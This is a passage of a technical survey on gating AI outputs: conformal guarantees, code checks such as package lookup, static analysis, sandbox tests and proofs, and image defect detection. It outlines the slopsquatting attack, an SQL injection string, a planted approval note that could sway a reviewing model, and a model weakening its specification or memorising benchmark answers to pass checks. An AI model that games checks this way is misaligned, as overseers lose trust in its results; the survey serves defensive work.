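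The guarantee holds for any model and any score, but a poor score makes the gate withhold more outputs. If the scores in the example were random, the gate would have to withhold about three quarters of all outputs to reach the same target, compared with 32% in the table. The rule also isn't much stricter than necessary. If the scores have no ties and the model would miss the target without a gate, average success will be at most 2/(*n* + 1) above the target, so no more than 95.4% in this example.

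However, the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 500 examples each, about 15% of those sets would produce a gate whose real success rate is below 94%.

### Guaranteeing the flawed share

Conformal risk control counts every withheld output as a success, so it limits the share of all requests that result in a flawed output being released. It does not limit the share of released outputs that are flawed, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. At the threshold of 0.7, it meets its 95% target, but 7.1% of the released outputs are flawed. Limiting the false discovery rate requires a different method.

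Conformal Alignment, a method by Gui and colleagues, controls the false discovery rate for a batch of new outputs. It uses the calibration set to estimate how many flawed outputs in the batch score above each possible threshold, then selects the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of flawed outputs among those above it is within the limit.

In a batch of 1,000 new outputs with the same mix as the example, 500 score above a threshold of 0.8. The calibration set had 10 flawed outputs above that threshold, and the method adds one for caution, so the estimate for the batch is 11/501 × 1,000 ≈ 22 flawed outputs. That is 4.4% of the 500, which is within a 5% limit. At a threshold of 0.7, the estimate is 50 flawed outputs among 680, or 7.3%, which exceeds the limit.

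This guarantee is also an average, and a batch with no released outputs counts as having a flawed share of zero. If the gate handles requests one at a time, each batch contains a single output, and the guarantee is no stronger than the one about flaws per request. Conformal Alignment therefore suits a hospital that processes a day's reports together better than it suits a live chatbot.

How much the method can release depends heavily on the model. In the trivia experiments in *Conformal Alignment*, about half the answers from OPT-13B were flawed, and under a 5% limit the method released almost none of them. About a quarter of the answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat were flawed, and under the same limit the method released half of its correct answers. A few hundred judged examples were enough for the method to work.

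Selective Generation, the method of Lee and colleagues, gives a stronger guarantee. It limits the flawed share with a stated level of confidence, so only a small fraction of calibration sets can produce a gate that breaks the limit. Lee and colleagues set the limit at 25% and the confidence at 98%. On questions people had typed into Google, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of the time, and 16% of those answers were flawed. Alpaca-7B, a weaker model, answered 32% of the time, and 7% of those answers were flawed.

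Lee and colleagues also reduced the number of human labels needed. They used some of the human labels to build an automatic labeller, put a limit on its error rate, and included that limit in the final guarantee. With 75% of the human labels, the gates let through answers to roughly as many questions as gates that used all the labels.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler procedure that gives the same kind of guarantee. For each threshold, it calculates the highest flawed share that is reasonably consistent with the calibration set. At 0.9 in the example, 3 of 160 released outputs were flawed. If the true share were 4.8%, 3 or fewer flawed outputs would turn up one time in twenty, so 4.8% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. At 0.8 the bound is 6.7%. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it as long as the bound stays within the limit. Of the thresholds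 in the table, only 0.9 satisfies a 5% limit, and it reduces coverage to 32%.

This kind of confidence takes more data than an average does. Even if no calibration output above the threshold is flawed, the designer needs 59 such outputs to support a 5% limit and 2,995 to support a 0.1% limit.

In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, with a 15% limit, COIN released 85% of a model's correct answers and Conformal Alignment released 49%. The comparison favours COIN because any trial in which the flawed share exceeded the limit scored zero. Conformal Alignment guarantees the limit only on average, so many of its trials could be expected to go slightly over. The scoring rule clearly affected the results, since a version of COIN with a looser bound, which can only release fewer answers, sometimes scored higher than the exact version.

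### Conf-Gen

Older conformal methods choose a set of possible answers to a question with a known right answer. Conf-Gen, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, also works with sequences of outputs, such as several attempts by a software agent, and people can judge success when no reference answer exists. Conformal risk control requires that a stricter setting never turn a success into a failure, but in Conf-Gen this only has to hold on average. This allowed the researchers to apply it to an image generator that rewrites its prompt until the picture no longer copies one from its training data.

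The question-answering test used 20 answers to each trivia question from LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model, and 2,000 questions for calibration. The method adds answers to a list until one scores above the threshold. A list succeeds if it contains at least one correct answer, which the user still has to find. Success rates met their targets, apart from small shortfalls that chance can explain. For most targets up to 84%, the lists were also shorter than those from an earlier conformal method.

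For targets of 85% or higher, the method could only return the longest possible list. No threshold reached these targets because, for roughly 15% of the questions, none of the 20 answers was right. Sampling more answers is unlikely to help much with questions like these.

The agent experiment used 542 tasks on real websites, such as finding a paper or reserving a hotel. An agent built on GPT-4.1 made up to ten attempts at each task and rated how much of the task it had completed. The gate accepted attempts until a rating passed the threshold. A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. With an average of under two attempts, Conf-Gen guaranteed at least one success more than 65% of the time. More attempts raised this to nearly 80%.

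This result has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4.1 also judged whether each attempt succeeded, so the guarantee applies to its verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Second, a failed attempt on a live website may already have booked the wrong hotel. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user choose which plan to carry out. If the simulation is accurate, this would make the method useful for commands to machines too.

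### When the guarantee fails

All these methods assume calibration outputs and live outputs are alike. Conformal risk control requires them to be exchangeable, which means shuffling them together would not change the statistics. An exam-style calibration set breaks this assumption if real users ask vaguer questions. A new model version, new system prompt or gradual drift after launch also breaks it.

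Retrying can also push the share of flawed outputs over the limit. Suppose the gate in the example, with its threshold at 0.7, asks for a new output whenever it blocks one. Each attempt has a 4.8% chance of releasing a flawed output and a 63.2% chance of releasing a sound one. If the attempts are independent, 7.1% of requests end in a flawed output, which is over the 5% limit. In practice the figure could be higher, because the requests that need a retry are often the hard ones. The designer therefore has to calibrate the whole process, including the retries.

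The guarantee also covers only what the definition counts as a flaw. In an experiment on chest X-rays, Gui and colleagues used an automatic labeller to compare each generated report with a radiologist's report on 14 possible findings. A report passed if at least 12 findings matched. It could therefore miss a collapsed lung and still pass, and a 5% limit would not cover such errors.

Even when every assumption holds, conformal risk control can allow a high rate of flawed answers for one kind of request, as long as the average stays within the limit. Suppose a medical assistant handles 1,000 requests, 900 about appointments and 100 about doses. It releases 10 flawed answers about appointments and 40 about doses. The total is 50 in 1,000, which meets a 5% limit, but 40% of the requests about doses got a flawed answer.

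The usual remedy is to calibrate the threshold separately for each kind of request. Each kind then needs its own judged examples, at least 19 for a 95% target and 999 for a 99.9% target. The designer also has to know in advance which kinds matter. Examples of rare and dangerous requests are the hardest to collect, so a fixed check or a human reviewer is most valuable for those requests.

### Whether automatic detection is possible

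Karbasi and colleagues asked whether a program could, even in principle, learn to detect whether a model hallucinates. In their mathematical setting, a "language" is the set of all true statements in one possible world. The program has a list of the possible worlds, but the list doesn't identify the real one. It receives true statements from the real world one at a time, and it can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it settles permanently on the right answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

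They proved that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the real world from true statements alone. Gold and Angluin's work on language learning had already shown that such identification is impossible for most collections of worlds.

A detector that sees only true statements cannot distinguish a false statement from a true one that has not come up yet. For example, statements might be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with either all of them true or only those up to some unknown number. The model produces all of them. If the detector keeps seeing only statements 1 to 10, it must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates, because statement 11 may well be false. Statement 11 then arrives as a true statement, and the detector must eventually reach the same conclusion again before statement 12 arrives. If this goes on forever, every statement is true and the detector has been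 wrong infinitely many times.

Labelled errors remove the problem. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for every countable collection of worlds if the detector sees every statement in turn, each labelled true or false. The detector checks whether the model would produce each false statement. It reports that the model does not hallucinate until it finds one the model would produce, which proves that the model does.

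The theorem has limited relevance to an output gate. It concerns judging a whole model given unlimited time, while a gate judges single outputs and may make some mistakes. The proof also assumes a model that answers no prompts and a detector with unlimited computing power. Conformal methods do not contradict the theorem, since they use labelled errors and guarantee only an error rate.

A company that trains a checker only on good outputs, such as approved reports or working programs, leaves out the most important examples, which are labelled errors. Labelling errors in prose usually requires expert judgement and is expensive, but for code it can be almost free because a compiler or a failed test does it automatically.

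## Checking generated code before it is run

AI-generated code is easier to check than other AI output because a machine can read it by fixed rules and then run it. There is also a lot of it. In organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, AI writes roughly half of all committed code (code saved to a project's shared history), according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode sells code-scanning products and gives no source for the figure.

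### One function and seven checks

Suppose an online shop's developer asks a model for a function that returns a customer's ten most recent orders, and the model writes this:

```python
import shopdb

def recent_orders(customer, limit=10):
    db = shopdb.connect("shop.db")
    query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{customer}' LIMIT {limit}"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

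The function looks finished but has four flaws. The model invented the `shopdb` package, an attacker can manipulate the query, the function doesn't sort the orders by date, and it returns every column, including stored card details. No single check is likely to catch all four. The table lists the usual checks, with rough times for a function this short.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it misses | Time |
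|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the language's grammar | Everything about its meaning | Milliseconds |
| Compiling and type checking | Names and types fit together | Wrong logic | Up to a few seconds |
| Package lookup | Every imported package exists | Whether the package is safe | Under a second per name |
| Static security analysis | The tool found no dangerous pattern it knows | Rules that nobody has given it | Seconds to minutes |
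| Tests in a sandbox | The results are right for the inputs tried | All other inputs | Seconds to minutes |
| Review by a second model | Another model raised no objection | Errors that both models make | Seconds to minutes |
| Formal proof | The code meets a written specification for every input | Mistakes in the specification | Seconds to check, but often hours or days to write |

Running the faster checks first usually saves time. Suppose type checking takes 1 second and rejects 10% of functions, while the tests take 60 seconds and reject 30%. Type checking first takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 60 = 55 seconds per function, compared with 60 + 0.7 × 1 = 60.7 seconds if the tests run first. If the checks reject functions independently, the fastest order is by each check's time divided by the fraction it rejects, lowest first.

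### Parsing, compiling and type checking

A parser rejects code with syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. Veracode found that nearly 100% of the code from current models was syntactically correct, so a parser rejects little of it.

A compiler translates code into a form a machine can run. In languages such as Java and C#, it also rejects undefined variables and text where the program needs a number. Python finds most such errors only when it reaches the faulty line, so many teams add a separate type checker, which reads optional labels such as `limit: int`. With that label, the checker would reject a call that passes the word "ten" as the limit. But ordinary type labels can't express "the most recent orders", and the example passes both checks once the import works.

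### Invented packages and the attack that registers them

Most Python and JavaScript projects install outside code from two public registries, PyPI and npm. A package checker lists the code's imports, ignores modules that come with the language, and looks up the rest in the registry. In the example, the checker doesn't find `shopdb`, so the model replaces it with `sqlite3`, which comes with Python.

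In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 39,969 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions and appeared in 2.2% to 3.4% of answers. On the same questions in 2024, invented names made up an average of 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The study did not cover agents that can search a registry as they work, which may invent fewer names.

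Small models that people run on their own computers can invent software packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 13% of the Python packages it mentioned and 45% of the Rust ones.

An invented name normally just causes an error, but an attacker can exploit it:

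1. The attacker asks models programming questions and collects the package names they invent.
2. The attacker registers malicious packages under those names, which is free.
3. A model later suggests one of the names to a developer.
4. The developer's package manager finds the name in the registry and installs the attacker's code.

Registering a malicious package under a name that a model has invented is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. The registries' rules block some of the names.

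The attack seems to be rare so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names had been accidentally public for most of that time, but people did not register the published names more often than the others, though the comparison was too small to detect a modest effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

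Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names that small local models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes, so a lookup would pass them. A lookup can also block correct code, because a package's name may differ from the name used to import it. For example, Python programmers install PyYAML but write `import yaml`. Earlier versions of Churilov's study made this mistake, counting 189 correct imports of real packages among the 1,394 mentions they classed as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5.

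A stricter check allows only packages on an approved list and sends any other name to a person for review. This delays some useful packages, but a malicious package can't pass just because it exists. The check must also happen before installation, because installing a package can run its code.

### Static security analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it. To find security flaws, it often traces data from the points where outsiders can enter it to the points where it can do harm. In the example, the customer's name goes straight into a database command. If someone enters `x' OR '1'='1` as a name, the condition becomes true for every row, and the function returns other people's orders. This is SQL injection, and analysers are good at recognising it. (A customer called O'Brien would break the query by accident.) The repair sends the name separately from the command:

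```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? LIMIT ?", (customer, limit))
```

Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) reports that AI models introduced a security flaw in 45% of coding tasks, a figure that is widely quoted. The company gave more than 100 models the same 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. Each task was a function with a gap and a comment describing the missing code, which the model could write safely or unsafely. The prompts did not mention security. Veracode checked the results with its own scanner and did not test whether the code worked.

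The 2026 figure is 44%, but the rate depends heavily on the type of flaw. Models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection in 83%. They avoided cross-site scripting, which lets one visitor's text run as code in another visitor's browser, in only 15%. They avoided log injection, which lets an outsider forge log entries, in 12%. A test with only SQL injection tasks would therefore have given a flaw rate of 17%, and one with only log injection tasks 88%.

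The 45% is the failure rate on tasks that Veracode chose, in which an unsafe answer was available. Much ordinary code offers no such choice, so the figure is not the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable, although IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* presents it that way. Veracode also tested models on their own, without the tools and reviews that a company might add. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that even the best model tested, GPT-5.5, failed 32% of the tasks.

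Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested coding agents by attacking the programs they wrote. They built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, told the agents only what each program should do, and used hidden tests to check whether the programs worked and were secure. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that worked and was secure on 25.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote programs that worked 89.1% of the time, but only 24.7% of all its programs both worked and were secure, so 72% of its working programs were vulnerable.

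These rates don't describe ordinary code either, because every task came from a known vulnerability and the selection favoured difficult tasks. The study is independent of Veracode, but several of the study's researchers work for Alibaba. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tasks and was one of the six models tested, ranking near the middle.

The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of their programs were working and secure, and worst on information exposure, where 0.7% were. Wu and colleagues suggest that a good programmer adds memory checks routinely, while deciding which data to withhold requires a policy that wasn't in the request. The `SELECT *` in the example has the same problem, because an analyser can't flag the card details unless someone has specified which columns are private.

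A gate shouldn't rely on the analyser alone when it sends code back for repair. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies and re-tested ten techniques for improving generated code. Feeding an analyser's warnings back to the model reduced the number of warnings, but a judging model rated the resulting code lower for every generator tested. On one set of programming problems, the share of correct solutions fell by up to 9.94 percentage points. Kadam suspects that the models had seen those problems in training and found no clear loss on newer ones. Rerunning the tests after every security repair is still sensible.

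### Rice's theorem

Static analysers make mistakes partly because they take shortcuts. Veracode's, for example, doesn't track the order in which statements run. But better engineering couldn't remove every mistake. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

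No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete the orders table. For any program *P* that never touches the table, a programmer could write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes the table. The new program would delete the table only if *P* finishes, so a checker that was always right about the deletion would also show whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether another program finishes.

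The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that can return "don't know". If the gate blocks everything the checker cannot prove safe, it can avoid false passes for that property, but it will also block some safe programs. For instance, a rule against building any database command from pieces of text would stop the injection in the example, but it would also block a harmless command whose only inserted piece is a number the program calculated itself. Programmers can usually avoid such false blocks by writing code in a form the checker accepts.

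The problem also doesn't arise for programs with a small, fixed number of possible states, because a checker can search all of them. Model checking does this for many industrial controllers.

### Tests in a sandbox

Tests run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Generated code might delete files or send data elsewhere, so the gate should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real passwords, little or no network access, limits on time and memory, and a disposable copy of any data.

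Suppose a test adds three orders for one customer and checks that the function returns three. The repaired function passes, but it doesn't sort by date, so for a customer with 50 orders it may well return the ten oldest. A test can expose this flaw only if it adds at least eleven orders and checks their dates.

Adding random test inputs helps catch common errors but not rare ones. If a function fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will miss the error 37% of the time, and 300 will miss it 5% of the time. If it fails on one input in a million, reducing the chance of missing the error to 5% takes about three million tests.

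Much of the evidence on weak tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write plausible but wrong patches, found the ones that the existing tests let through, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 AI-written patches that had passed the original tests.

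In one task, a program had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail if the password was stored as a number. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

Some of the rejections may be wrong. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the original human fix, and Yu and colleagues had to correct them. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with bad tests, not the share of correct patches that were rejected. Without those 53 tasks, the tests still rejected 1,683 patches. Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of patches that passed their tests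 were wrong.

Software maintainers reject even more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had previously accepted. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be accepted. Some of the rejected patches were wrong, and others were only badly written. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models had no chance to revise their work as a human contributor would.

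Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the task description had serious faults. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

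That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set, yet the leading system scored 97% by September 2026, according to Kadam. This is hard to explain unless models had been trained on the answers, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions from memory. A gate should therefore keep at least some of its tests hidden from the model that writes the code.

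Tests that a model writes for its own code may miss the same problems the model overlooked when writing it. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, an agent based on Kimi-K3 had to write code to import files in YAML, a format for structured data. It wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they revealed. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because it used a YAML loader that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects. Two other agents chose a safe loader and passed all the tests.

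### Review by a second model

A second model can read the request and the code together and flag problems that the tests do not cover. In the example, it might flag that the function returns card details or that it is unclear who is allowed to call it. Its approval can still be wrong, and a note in the code such as "security team has approved this" might influence the model.

A reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the code. Wu and colleagues tested six agents on 450 tasks and found that different agents succeeded on different tasks. The best agent produced working, secure code for 113 tasks, but at least one of the six did so for 198. Wu and colleagues conclude that having a second model review the first model's code would catch more flaws. Their result supports this only indirectly, because the agents did not review each other's code. A reviewer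 choosing among the six agents' code would reach 198 only if it picked a working, secure version every time there was one, and no agent produced one for the other 252 tasks.

A model may also be better at finding flaws than at avoiding them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that a model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities is separate from the security of the code it writes. This is a reason to review code in a separate step, even when the same model writes and reviews it.

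The reviewer probably needs specific instructions, such as a list of private columns and permitted users to check the code against. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs that worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but this general reminder did little to reduce flaws such as information exposure.

Review also uses model calls that could instead be used to generate more versions of the code. Kadam compared a reviewer agent with generating several versions and keeping the one that ranked best, mainly on an analyser's results. With the same number of model calls, the second method did as well or better in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on each measure that the ranking did not use. The comparison tested how well each method improved code, so it does not show how well a reviewer would decide what to block.

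An uncertainty score can help decide which code needs a slower check. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of open models as they wrote programs. In the best case, the classifier scored a correct program above an incorrect one 90% of the time. When a program was known to be wrong, a related method ranked a faulty line among its top three candidates 81% of the time. Accuracy generally fell on real software projects, so the score is better for deciding which code to check first than for releasing code without tests.

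### Proving that code meets a specification

A formal proof covers every input, including those that nobody thought to test. The developer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the function must do. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this purpose, a verifier translates the code and specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to show that no input can break the specification. The developer often has to add hints, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, another such language, the developer supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

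A language model can write the code, the hints and the proof without being trusted, because the proof checker rejects faulty proofs. But both languages let an author assume a statement without proving it, so the gate must reject unapproved assumptions. It must also stop the model from changing the specification to something easier to prove. The solver sometimes runs out of time on a correct program, which the gate must then block.

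A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and it can be hard to spot when a specification is incomplete. The table adds one requirement at a time to a specification for the function in the example.

| Requirement | A bad function that still passes |
|---|---|
| Return at most ten orders, all belonging to the customer | Always returns an empty list |
| Return exactly ten, or as many as the customer has if fewer | Returns the same order ten times |
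| Never return an order twice | Returns the ten oldest orders |
| Never leave out an order newer than one returned | Returns the right orders, with their card details |

Wu and colleagues worded the task descriptions in their benchmark so that both the vulnerable and the repaired version of each program would satisfy them. Even a proof that a program met such a specification would not show that it was secure.

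A proof also depends on its assumptions about what surrounds the code. If it models the database as a simple list of orders, it does not cover a lost connection or two customers with the same name. Writing a full specification for a whole shop would be a large project, but writing one for a small, very important part may be worthwhile, such as the rule for who can see an order.

### Checking code while the model writes it

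A gate could also scan code piece by piece as the model writes it. This takes a lot of compute because a new line can change the meaning of earlier ones, so each scan has to start from the beginning. If a 1,000-token file arrives in 20 pieces of 50 tokens, scanning everything received so far after each piece means processing 50 + 100 + … + 1,000 = 10,500 tokens, over ten times as many as a single scan at the end.

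Most checks need the finished code, but a checker can look up a package name as soon as the import line is complete.

### Outages and the dispute over Amazon

Code can pass every check and still fail in production, where it has to handle real traffic and work with other systems. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code went into use before their teams fully understood it. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools, and recorded the leaders' opinions rather than the results of investigations.

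The cause of an outage can be disputed even for a single company. IT Brew reports that the Financial Times saw an internal Amazon briefing note about several recent outages. One contributing factor listed in the note was the use of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Amazon replied that only one of the outages was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, was not affected.

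The two accounts could both be true, because AI can contribute to an outage without writing any code, for example by giving an engineer bad advice about a change to a live system. If Amazon's account is right, checking generated code would not have prevented these outages. Any safeguard would have had to check the advice or the change itself.

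## Checking generated images

A compiler rejects broken code without knowing what the code is for. No tool does this for pictures, so a checker has to look for particular faults. Suppose a furniture shop asks an image model for "three red chairs and a round wooden table, with a cat asleep under the table". The gate may need to ask four separate questions about the result:

| Question | Compare the image with | Usual check | An image that fails |
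|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match the prompt? | The prompt | Yes/no questions to a model that reads images | Two chairs |
| Is anything visibly malformed? | General knowledge of how things look | The same kind of model, or a trained defect detector | A chair with five legs |
| Is it true to a real thing? | Photographs, data or measurements | Direct comparison | A well-drawn chair that the shop doesn't sell |
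| Does it contain prohibited material? | The provider's policy and the law | Classifiers trained on that policy | A sexualised picture of a real person |

An image can pass three of these and fail the fourth, so a single quality score is of little use to a gate.

### Asking questions about the prompt

A common way to check an image against its prompt uses a vision-language model, which takes images and answers questions about them in text:

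1. A language model splits the prompt into yes/no questions, each about one fact.
2. The vision-language model receives the image and answers each question separately.
3. A program combines the answers into a verdict.

The shop's prompt gives six questions. Are there exactly three chairs? Are they all red? Is the table round? Is it wooden? Is there a cat under it? Is the cat asleep? The sixth question makes sense only if there is a cat, so if the fifth answer is "no", the program should count the sixth as "no" too.

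Suppose the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If the gate requires six yeses, a perfect image passes with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The gate therefore blocks about a quarter of perfect images. Allowing one "no" seems a reasonable remedy, but it is a bad one:

| Rule | Perfect image passes | Image with one wrong fact passes | Image with two wrong facts passes |
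|---|---|---|---|
| All six answers are yes | 74% | 4% | 0.2% |
| At least five are yes | 97% | 78% | 8% |
| All six are yes, each by a majority of three independent answers | 96% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |

An image with one wrong fact usually gets exactly one "no", so it passes the looser rule. If 200 of 1,000 images have one wrong fact and the rest have none, the strict rule releases 596 images, of which 1.3% are flawed. The looser rule releases 931, of which 17% are flawed, only slightly below the 20% that would be flawed without a gate.

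The third rule looks best, but it relies on errors being independent. A model that mistakes a folded blanket for a cat will probably do so all three times. Using a different model or a close-up of the area under the table should help more than repeating the question. The shop could also allow a miss only on minor details, such as whether the cat is asleep, and require the number of chairs to be correct.

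### Visible defects

A chair with five legs can pass all six questions, because the prompt doesn't mention legs. A natural addition is to ask the model whether anything looks malformed. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 vision-language models on that question. The test used 475 generated images, each with one obvious defect, such as an extra finger or a broken reflection, and 356 real photographs.

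The last two columns of this table apply some of the measured rates to a supply of images in which 10% have a defect:

| Checker | Defects caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Coverage | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.3% | 31.7% | 63% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% | 86% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0% | 95% | 5.5% |
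| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% | 99.5% | 9.6% |
| People | 100% | 0.5% | 90% | 0% |

Newer versions of most of these models exist, and their rates will differ. But the spread is a reason not to choose a checker by its general reputation. GPT-5.4 would have been almost useless here, and the small, cheap Flash Lite would have suited many services better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The real rate of false blocks may be higher, because a gate checks generated images rather than photographs. Zhang and colleagues also tested 119 generated scenes to which they had not yet added a defect. They asked where the defect was and what was wrong, with "none of these" as the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all of these questions correctly for 96% of the photographs but for under 1% of the generated scenes.

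A model can also be right that an image is defective but wrong about the defect. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly every defective image, but correctly located and described the defect in only 53% of them. That is good enough for blocking images but a problem for repairing them, since an editing tool might redraw a good hand and leave the bad one.

*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate checker for each type of defect, such as missing legs or deformed faces. Each checker zooms in on every person in the image and gets ten labelled example images with its question. The system flags the image if any checker finds a defect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the share of defects caught from 44% to 91%, while the share of flagged images that really had a defect fell from 82% to 76%.

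That is a bigger drawback than it seems, because about two thirds of the test images were defective. With that mix, the figures imply that the share of sound images wrongly flagged rose from roughly 20% to roughly 60%. Burgess and colleagues used F1, which combines precision and recall. Their system scored 0.82, and a program that flagged every image would have scored about 0.81. Both estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over five datasets. False alarms build up under an any-yes rule. Ten checkers that each wrongly flag 5% of sound images would together flag 40% of them if their errors were independent.

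A company can still adapt the method to its own products, because it works with a few hundred labelled images. However, it did much worse on misshapen objects, with an F1 of 0.40, than on people, which is a drawback for a shop that needs to check images of furniture.

Burgess and colleagues also found that the wording of a checker's instructions can act as a hidden threshold. Instructions written by language models tended to tell the checker to flag a defect only if it was very confident, but telling it to flag doubtful cases worked better on their test. Flagging only when very confident might still be right for a gate that receives mostly sound images.

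People don't always agree on what counts as a defect. Ten people reviewed 600 images for malformed hands, and by majority vote they found only 62% of the defects labelled in the datasets. The hands they disagreed about were often small, blurred or partly hidden. People caught every defect in *SalArt-VQA* because Zhang and colleagues had selected defects that were easy to see. A designer should therefore write down what counts as a malformed hand before anyone labels a calibration set.

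### Why diffusion models draw extra fingers

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* that some of these models' hallucinations are blends of things in the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on simple pictures that could each contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape. About 5% of the pictures the model generated contained a repeated shape.

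An experiment with plain numbers shows how this can happen. The training data clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Near the end of the process, a perfect denoiser would push a value of 1.49 down towards 1 and a value of 1.51 up towards 2. A neural network learns a smoother version of this sudden change, so it pushes values near 1.5 only weakly and leaves some of them there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact mathematical function, these in-between values disappeared. They suggest that six-fingered hands arise in a similar way.

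This led to a detector that needs no reference. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the finished picture. These predictions settle for a sound picture but tend to keep changing for a hallucination. The detector measures their variance over a range of steps and rejects pictures whose variance exceeds a threshold. On the simple shapes, it removed 95% of hallucinations and kept 95% of sound pictures. On about 130 generated hands, it removed 80% of hallucinations and kept 81% of sound pictures.

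*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that outperformed that detector in a test with 128 generated hands. The score estimates how many independent ways the model allows a finished picture to vary. A model that has learned hands properly can vary the pose or the skin tone. If the model can also vary the number of fingers, the score rises.

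They regard any such filter as a partial solution, because the model must first spend computation on images that the filter will discard. Their alternative steers the model away from high scores during generation. A simpler change, adding a little fresh noise at each step, may also help. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) compares two common ways of running a diffusion model and explains why DDIM, which adds no such noise, hallucinates more. The noise can move an image out of the middle when it is stuck there.

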